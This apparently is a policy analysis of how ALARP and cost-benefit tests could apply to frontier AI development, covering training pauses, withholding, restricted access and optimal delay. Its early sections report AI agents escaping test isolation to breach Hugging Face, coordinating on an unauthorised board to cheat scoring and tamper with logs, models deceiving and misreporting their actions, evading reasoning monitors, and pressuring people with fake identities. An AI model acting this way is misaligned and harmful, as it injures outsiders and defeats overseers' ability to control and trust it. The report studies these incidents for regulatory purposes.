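A developer that stops a training run partway keeps some of what it has paid for, because it can usually restart from the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Thieves can steal checkpoints too, and OpenAI has begun encrypting those of Astra and similar models.

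Stopping a training run also can't prevent harm the model has already done. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it should have been working offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

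### Harm to outsiders before any release

The most serious known case of harm during testing is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

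*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single research model drove most of the activity in the breach, and that OpenAI never intended to release it. A ban on releasing that model would therefore have made no difference. A ban on training larger models might not have helped either, because OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

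Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

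The investigation was brief and relied on access that OpenAI granted. However, the investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had first emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Being able to stop a run is of little use if nobody recognises the reason to stop it. Even the much faster response in September took more than half as long as the July agents had needed to develop their cheat.

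OpenAI's technical report on the incident also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, it was guarding its unreleased models less closely than the ones it sold. Testers have a reason to remove guardrails, because they want to measure everything a model can do. But a developer that withholds a dangerous model cannot assume that the model is under tighter control in the laboratory than it would be after release.

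Other developers have had similar failures. A press article posted by Rep. Lieu's office reports that a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test and gave the model internet access. Anthropic has also disclosed that test versions of its models accessed outside platforms. Meta's case is a problem for proposals that rely on independent testing before release, because the testing exposed an outsider to harm.

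A developer can reduce this danger without giving up the model by cutting it off from the internet. OpenAI did so before it resumed training its most capable models, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. This is an ordinary safeguard and much less burdensome than not training. It is not fully reliable, because the models in OpenAI's July and September incidents should both have been offline. Cutting off access also makes it harder to find out how a model behaves with the internet access that many customers would give it.

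### Withholding a trained model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of faults in the model's own behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

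Withholding the model protected OpenAI's customers from these faults, but staff who used it could still encounter them. OpenAI also reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it still had weights to protect. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

OpenAI has therefore added controls on internal use. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported. Staff may now use a model like Astra only after it passes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it follows human intentions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

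These controls may become less effective as models improve. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, its category for models that can help build better AI. A company could keep such a model from the public and still use it to develop a stronger one.

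A developer that withholds a model loses sales, and competitors may gain customers in the meantime. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. But the developer can still use the model itself, so its overall loss is smaller than the lost sales.

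If a developer decides before training that it will never release a model, the case for training depends on internal use alone. Suppose training would cost £150 million, internal use would be worth £200 million to the developer, and the expected harm to health and safety from testing, theft and internal use is £40 million. Not training would sacrifice £200 million but save £150 million, a net sacrifice of £50 million. That is only 1.25 times the harm it prevents. If not training counts as a measure under ALARP, a developer facing a disproportion factor of 10 would have to give up the model. It could train the model only if

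I − T > D × R

where I is the value of internal use, T the cost of training, D the disproportion factor and R the value of the risk. With these figures, internal use would have to be worth more than £550 million. Reserving the strongest models for internal use, which some people at both companies have discussed, could therefore be harder to defend under ALARP than releasing them. A release adds to the risk, but it may add far more to the profit that counts as the developer's sacrifice.

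### Restricted access

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. If those organisations maintain important software, restricting access can give them time to find and fix flaws before criminals have a comparable model.

OpenAI combined restricted access with a wider release of GPT-6 Astra. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the strongest hacking functions. OpenAI planned to extend these later to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*.

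Restricting access greatly reduces the number of people who might misuse a model. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attack someone with it. A release to 50 million people would give it to about 500 attackers. A group of 2,000 users chosen at random would have about a 1 in 50 chance of including an attacker, and vetting should lower that chance. The model could still reach criminals if one of those users lost control of an account.

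Choosing trustworthy users does much less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative. According to the article posted by Lieu's office, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, said that Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

The evidence on Astra is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access forbidden decoy systems in 56% of difficult tasks when run without the safeguards used in public products, while Astra stayed within its task. Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Because a model can stay within limits in some tests but not others, a good result in the developer's own tests is not enough reason to give even trusted users a model that can act alone.

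Restricted access is easy to tighten or relax as long as the developer has not published the weights. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, publishing increasingly large versions between February and November. OpenAI could look for misuse before publishing a more capable version, but it could not take back the versions already published. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the delay of another downloadable model by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

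A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but another company may already have trained a model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. If those protections fail, switching off GPT-6.2 would not remove what the other company's model had learned from it.

### Disabling some capabilities

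A developer can also give everyone a model but make it refuse certain requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high refusal rate reduces misuse but doesn't prevent it, because a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and a developer can suspend a suspicious account. One forbidden answer is also rarely enough for a serious attack.

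Restricting access also burdens people with legitimate requests. OpenAI tightened the default limits for GPT-6.2 because its tests showed that the new models were better at finding and exploiting flaws. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the V8 software inside it, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, OpenAI accepts that the new limits block some legitimate research and make GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. An ALARP assessment would not count the resulting loss to a hospital whose software remained vulnerable.

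"Disabled" is also slightly misleading, since the capability usually remains in the weights. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. A thief who obtained the weights and removed the guardrails might have the same capability, and so might an employee with access to an unguarded version.

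A developer could remove the capability more thoroughly by training a model that never acquires it. That would also protect against theft, but the result would be a different model, probably one worse at ordinary programming too.

### Which options end the activity

Restricting access and disabling capabilities are clearly safeguards on a continuing activity, because the developer still supplies the model. Under ALARP, the developer can compare the cost of each restriction with the risk it removes. If the cost of a smaller user group or a stricter refusal rule would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, the developer can choose a milder restriction.

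Withholding release is harder to classify. If a standard covers only sales, withholding a model ends the whole activity, because the developer no longer supplies that model to customers. But the developer must still protect the weights, isolate the model during tests and supervise the staff who use it. From Hugging Face's point of view, OpenAI's research model was part of a continuing activity even though OpenAI had no plan to sell it. A standard that covers development should therefore treat withholding as a safeguard against misuse by customers and continue to apply ALARP to everything the developer does with the model afterwards.

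Stopping a run is also a safeguard if the developer means to correct a fault and restart. If the developer abandons the run and deletes every copy, the activity ends for that model, just as it would if training had never begun. But the company may still be in much the same business, since it can train another model more safely. OpenAI did not go as far as deletion when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it kept the base model and soon released a successor.

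Stopping all training of new models is different in kind, because a company that did so would no longer develop frontier AI, though it could go on selling its existing models. It would have no new model for a safeguard to make safer, and it could not replace the lost capability by choosing another design.

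## Estimating the net benefit of a general-purpose model

A justification test for a frontier model would have to compare releasing it with the no-action alternative, in which people keep using the models they already have. The net benefit is

N = (B₁ − B₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

where B₁ and H₁ are society's benefits and harms from AI if the developer releases the model, and B₀ and H₀ are the benefits and harms if it does not. B₁ − B₀ is the incremental benefit.

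The total value of AI is the wrong figure to use, as an invented example shows (amounts are in billions of pounds a year).

| | Without the new model | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of all AI | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| Harm from all AI | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Net benefit | 90 | 89 | −1 |

The model leaves society £1 billion a year worse off, but a test based on totals would approve it because AI as a whole still does £89 billion more good than harm after the release. Using totals also means counting the same benefits repeatedly. If ten developers each cited the full £100 billion in their applications, together they would claim ten times the benefit that exists.

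### What consumers would pay to keep AI

Most research on the benefits of AI measures the total benefit. The best-known estimates are of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults who use AI, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly assigned payment. There were seven possible payments, ranging from $1 to $500, and the share of people who accepted each one was used to estimate how much compensation users would need.

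| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The annual surplus is the average compensation multiplied by the number of users and by 12. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey raised it to $183 billion in July 2026. The surplus is far larger than what consumers pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion in 2024, when four leading companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the US.

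The $124.50 average depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts those people at $500 each, so they contribute at least $60 of the average. Nobody knows how much they would want, or whether people would answer the same way if the money were real. The surplus also leaves out producers' profits and any effects on people who don't use AI.

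The main problem with using the survey in a justification test is that it measures how much people would want to be paid to give up every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $500 to give up AI altogether might want nothing to give up one model, because they could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who use several tools did not value AI significantly more. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

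The change between surveys is a slightly better guide to the incremental benefit. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month, or about $31 billion a year for the 99 million people who were already users. This increase includes the effects of every developer's improvements and of people getting better at using AI. If ten new models had contributed equally to it, each would have added about $3 billion, less than 2% of the total surplus. Between March and July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, although developers kept releasing stronger models. The fall may be sampling error, but it doesn't support the idea that each new model brings consumers a large gain.

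Researchers could measure the incremental benefit more directly by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month. The answers would still leave out the benefits of uses that nobody has discovered yet.

### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is a good place to look for the effects of new models because companies keep detailed records of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

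AI did not cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more. Developers were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

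He et al. tried to measure how much each of three stronger Anthropic models released during their study (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) added to output, but could not. Staff were using AI more heavily every month, so output would have risen after almost any date the researchers picked. An imaginary release in August 2025 appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. If researchers with 196,212 pull requests and two years of records cannot isolate the benefit of one model at one company, a regulator is unlikely to do so for a whole country. A company could get a better estimate by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its programmers and leaving the other half with the old one.

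More pull requests are not necessarily worth more to customers either. The added changes were larger than before and included many new features, which suggests that staff were not just splitting up their work to reach the target. But each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that programmers later reversed, but they did not measure what the extra code was worth.

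Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to answering that. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

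This study compares generations of tools, so it gives some idea of what each added. Code completion raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside the programmer raised them by 20%, which seems to account for the whole 30% increase. The newest tools therefore produced many more commits but few, if any, more releases. A regulator would credit them with a sizeable benefit if it counted commits, but almost none if it counted releases.

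Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The data cannot show whether the extra apps are poor or whether good apps are taking longer to attract users. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefit could be larger.

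### Profits and scientific discoveries

Company profits are one possible measure of economy-wide benefits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey, conducted in May and June, of 1,719 people at organisations of many kinds. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of organisations expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

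A year of new models may have brought benefits that the survey would not show. Companies report only whether AI raised their profits at all, so one whose gain had tripled would give the same answer as before. If competing companies all become more efficient, they may also have to cut their prices, so customers benefit instead of shareholders. But a developer cannot use the survey to prove a large gain, because the answers are people's own impressions and do not distinguish between models.

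Scientific results are easier to trace to a particular model but harder to value. Suppose a model helps a mathematician prove a conjecture that has been open for decades. Proof-checking software can establish that the proof is correct, but its value depends partly on how long mathematicians would have needed without the model. If they would have needed five more years, the model's contribution is having the proof five years sooner. People may also reasonably disagree about how to divide the credit between the model and the mathematician.

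### What developers disclose about harm

Developers publish more about the dangers of their models than about the benefits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, comes close to a justification test. It requires the company to publish regular reports with its reasoning on whether benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) makes a looser commitment, stating that the company's risk framework takes benefits into account.

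Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, covered February 2026. It describes how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic gave its overall ratings in words, rating the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty.

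A risk rated "very low" cannot be subtracted from a benefit of $172 billion, because the rating does not give a probability. If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, a one-in-10,000 chance is an expected loss of £1 billion and a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of £10 million, yet both chances might be rated very low. Anthropic later raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low. In a document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers cannot tell from the new rating whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

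Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". But the test covered the company as a whole, including models it used only internally, and the main benefit in the summary was that staying in business let Anthropic do other useful things, such as informing the world about AI and showing that safer practices are workable. A company could pass such a test while releasing a model that did more harm than good. According to the investor service Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models still passed, even though the company had raised its rating of one risk. That may be right, but without figures nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the risk would have to get before the models failed.

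The 186-page August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* says that Anthropic set out its reasoning about misalignment more formally in that report than its reasoning about weapons or automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but did not.

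Anthropic tries to separate the risk its own models add from the risk that would exist if every developer behaved as it does. This is closer to what a justification test requires, but the baseline is other companies' models. A test of one new model would also have to compare it with Anthropic's previous ones. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

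Claude Fable 5 illustrates how such a comparison could work. When its filters detect a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests. If the filters also work against determined attackers, Fable 5 adds very little harm from hacking. It also adds very little benefit for people who defend computer systems, so a fair comparison that leaves out the harm would have to leave out that benefit too.

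### Attempts to weigh one model

No published study appears to weigh all the benefits of one frontier model against all its harms. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest attempts, but it covers only cybersecurity. In its mathematical model, a developer decides how long to let defenders use a new AI model before releasing it to everyone. Defenders and attackers then race to find the same flaws. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it to users, who take time to install it. An attacker must find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus what the developer loses by delaying the release.

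Landolt and colleagues conclude that giving defenders the model early is better than releasing it to defenders and attackers at once or to neither. They also mention a counted benefit, the 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in its Firefox browser using Claude Mythos Preview before the model's public release. But they take their estimates of how quickly each side would work from a panel of language models, and they leave out everyone who would use the model for something other than security. Their result is therefore better evidence about how to release a model than about whether its benefits exceed its harms.

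The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harms and benefits of releasing downloadable models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them might cause 100,000 deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. But it concludes that the benefits are probably larger, because researchers could use the models to reduce later dangers and the public would become more aware of the risks. It does not recommend release, because the deaths would be a large harm and the benefits are uncertain.

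That conclusion depends on a very high estimate of the later dangers. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Releasing the models would then prevent more deaths than it caused in a year if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000. No experiment could detect an effect that small or show whether it was an increase or a decrease. The post acknowledges that the case for release would probably fail if governments and companies could be relied on to handle future risks well.

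### Why a reliable figure is hard to get

The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what people will do with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies this uncertainty about later effects as a particular difficulty in deciding whether to deploy a model, and warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of. Customers may also find valuable uses that the developer never tested, so an early estimate could be too low for both harms and benefits. Users can retrain a downloadable model and weaken its safeguards after the regulator has finished its assessment.

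The people who benefit are often not the people harmed. A programmer in California may save hours of work with a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital in another country. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can justify releasing the model even if nobody compensates the patients. Radiation protection partly solves this problem by limiting the dose each person may receive, but such limits are hard to copy for AI.

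Even among users, the evidence on who gains is mixed. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* describes a study of 160,000 programmers in which AI raised output by 3.6%, with nearly all the gain going to experienced programmers. A study by He and colleagues found roughly equal gains across seniority levels. A common objection to consumer surplus is that it favours rich people, who can ask for more money. That seems to matter less here, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI.

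Small chances of enormous harm are the most serious obstacle to estimating net benefit. Suppose a model's benefits exceed its ordinary harms by £2 billion. At £2 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost £16,000 trillion, so releasing the model would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of human extinction by less than about one in eight million. Assessors need only decide whether the increase is above or below that threshold. But no current test of a frontier model can distinguish an increase of one in a million, which would make release not worthwhile, from one in 100 million, which would leave it worthwhile.

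### Judging without a full calculation

Authorities can sometimes decide without a precise figure. British ministers approved the Rolls-Royce reactor without converting its benefits and harms into a common unit. This works when the benefits are clearly larger, as for a model that found new antibiotics and could not design toxins, or when the harms are, as for a model that offers customers little improvement but makes attacks much easier. For models in between, a qualitative judgement mostly conceals the disagreement about catastrophic risk. It would be more honest for the authority to publish the level of risk at which its decision would change, such as the one in eight million above, and explain why it believes the actual risk is lower.

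An authority could also judge a class of models. This suits the available evidence, since Demirer and colleagues could compare generations of coding tools, while He and colleagues could not separate individual models. It would also be easier to ask whether society should have models that can help amateurs make biological weapons than to ask this about each product. But a favourable decision for the class could cover a model that adds a lot of danger and very little benefit, so the authority would have to reopen the decision when a new model went well beyond the rest.

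The EU instead prohibits certain uses of AI, whatever model a company uses, under Article 5 of its AI Act. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software may therefore be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another. An amendment adds a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

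Bans on particular uses of a model resemble the prohibition on radioactive toys, because lawmakers decide once that a purpose is not good enough and nobody has to calculate the benefits each time. They also leave the model available for useful work. A regulator could approve uses as well as ban them, as medicine regulators do, and each use would be easier to test than the whole model.

But banning a use mainly stops people who obey the law or whom the police can catch. A terrorist who wants to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law, so another prohibition adds little. A list of approved uses would not have stopped the models that attacked Hugging Face either, because nobody had chosen that use. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks but not to show that a model's benefits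 outweigh its harms. For risks that arise as soon as a model exists, an authority would have to judge the model or its class before training.

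## Delaying a model until safeguards mature, or giving it up

A model that would do more harm than good if released today might be beneficial on balance in two years, once its developer has built better safeguards. Never releasing it would lose those later benefits, while releasing it now would mean accepting a risk that waiting could reduce. Whether to wait, and for how long, depends mostly on how much is lost with each year of delay and how quickly the risk falls.

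### A rule for how long to wait

Let c be the cost of waiting for a year, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p(t) the probability that the model causes one if the developer releases it after t years. Suppose that work on safeguards lowers this probability from p₀ towards a floor p₁, the part of the risk that no safeguard can remove, at a rate k:

p(t) = p₀ at the start, and p(t) = p₁ + (p₀ − p₁)e^(−kt) after t years

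The total expected cost of waiting t years is then

C(t) = ct + p(t)L

Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as it removes more expected loss than it costs. The two are equal when

k(p₀ − p₁)L e^(−kt) = c

so the best delay is

t* = (1/k) ln[k(p₀ − p₁)L / c]

If the logarithm is negative, even the first day of waiting costs more than it is worth, and the developer should not wait.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% now and could eventually fall to 0.1%. Let k be 0.7, so the removable part of the risk halves roughly every year, and let L be $100 trillion, very roughly what the world produces in a year. At first, waiting reduces expected loss at a rate of $630 billion a year. If society loses $100 billion of benefits for each year without the model, the best delay is about 2.6 years. If it loses $1 trillion a year, the best delay is zero.

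The table compares the three choices when waiting costs $100 billion a year (amounts are in billions of dollars).

| | Release now | Wait 2.6 years | Give the model up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | 0 | 263 | All of them |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.24% | 0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | 1,000 | 243 | 0 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 506 | The model's whole benefit |

Giving up the model is the best choice only if its whole benefit is below about $0.5 trillion. At $100 billion a year, the model would have to stay useful for about five years to be worth that much. Few models stay useful that long, so the rule applies better to a capability that many successive models will share, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, than to a single product.

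### Whether safeguards improve during the wait

The rule depends most on k, the speed at which safeguards improve. If they don't improve, waiting only adds cost, and the choice is between releasing the model now and giving it up. The next table varies k and keeps the other figures the same.

| k | Yearly fall in the removable risk | Best delay | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | None | 1,000 |
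| 0.3 | 26% | 3.3 years | 764 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.6 years | 506 |
| 2.0 | 86% | 1.4 years | 295 |

The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow. The useful work is finished sooner if progress is faster, and the benefits of waiting don't justify the delay if progress is very slow.

Nobody has measured k for a frontier model. After OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, Astra refused far more prohibited hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the delay. Astra is also more capable at hacking, which makes each request that gets through more dangerous.

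OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If a developer keeps making its model more capable during the delay, this can raise the risk as fast as new safeguards lower it.

Progress also depends on what the developer's staff can do while they wait, because safety researchers need to run models too. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

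### Other weak points in the rule

The value of L is even less certain. At £2 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost about $21,000 trillion. If L is that large and the other figures stay the same, the best delay is about ten years, with a total cost of about $22 trillion. Nearly all of that cost comes from the 0.1% risk that safeguards cannot remove. For harm on that scale, the size of this remaining risk matters far more than the length of the delay, and giving the model up is better unless its benefits are enormous.

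The cost of waiting depends on whose losses count. Under ALARP, the developer counts only its own lost profit, and the disproportion factor multiplies the value of the risk. Suppose the developer's profit is $20 billion of the $100 billion a year, the factor is ten, and the catastrophe consists entirely of deaths and injuries. If the developer must wait until the sacrifice of waiting another day is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, the delay rises from 2.6 years to 8.2.

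Current models are unlikely to have much commercial value after eight years, so the duty would in effect require the developer to give the model up. ALARP could thus turn a delay, which looks like an ordinary safeguard, into a permanent refusal without anyone considering what customers would lose.

The rule also assumes that the developer controls the risk. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting may prevent very little. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Axios reported that the company was concerned about what would happen if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on. This is a good argument against a long delay by one company, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, which is unlikely to change who leads the industry.

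### The value of keeping the choice open

The analysis so far has assumed that the probabilities are known and that waiting only makes the model safer. Waiting can also reveal how dangerous the model was to begin with. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this benefit in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that could be developed now or later. Because development is irreversible, developing the land now gives up the chance to use what people later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss matters even to a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

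Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model has an 80% chance of being good, in which case publishing it would bring $10 billion of benefits, and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case publishing it would cause a $30 billion loss. Publishing now has an expected value of $2 billion. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to $9 billion, but suppose that by then researchers will know which kind of model it is. The developer would publish only a good one, so waiting is worth 80% of $9 billion, or $7.2 billion.

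Two changes to the example reverse the answer.

| Situation | Release now ($ billion) | Wait a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, and researchers learn the truth within a year | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Published weights, and only public use reveals the truth | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Model on the developer's computers, and researchers learn the truth within a year | 7.6 | 7.2 |

In the second row, the developer learns nothing by waiting a year, so the delay only loses a year of benefits. In the third, the developer can switch off a harmful model after $2 billion of damage, which makes an early release much less dangerous. Option value is therefore a strong reason not to publish weights early, but a weaker reason against a release that the developer can reverse. It also favours delaying a model over giving it up, because a permanent refusal also removes the option to decide later.

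The second row matters because developers learn some things only once a model is in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that laboratory tests miss some failures that appear only when a model handles the full range of real requests. She describes a way to find these failures from how users respond.

But a developer can often learn from use without releasing the model to everyone. OpenAI found through internal use that when a new long-running model reached the limits of its test environment, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. Giving selected customers access can reveal more, because they use a model for a wider range of work than the developer's staff do. The need to learn from use is therefore a good reason to let some outsiders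 use the model, but it does little to justify going straight to general release.

### What economists conclude about waiting

Economic models of AI adoption disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster. If it does, some businesses that have adopted it cannot go back to the old technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe.

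The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Businesses adopt it too quickly when they don't bear all the damage, and the same rule for every sector usually cannot fully correct this.

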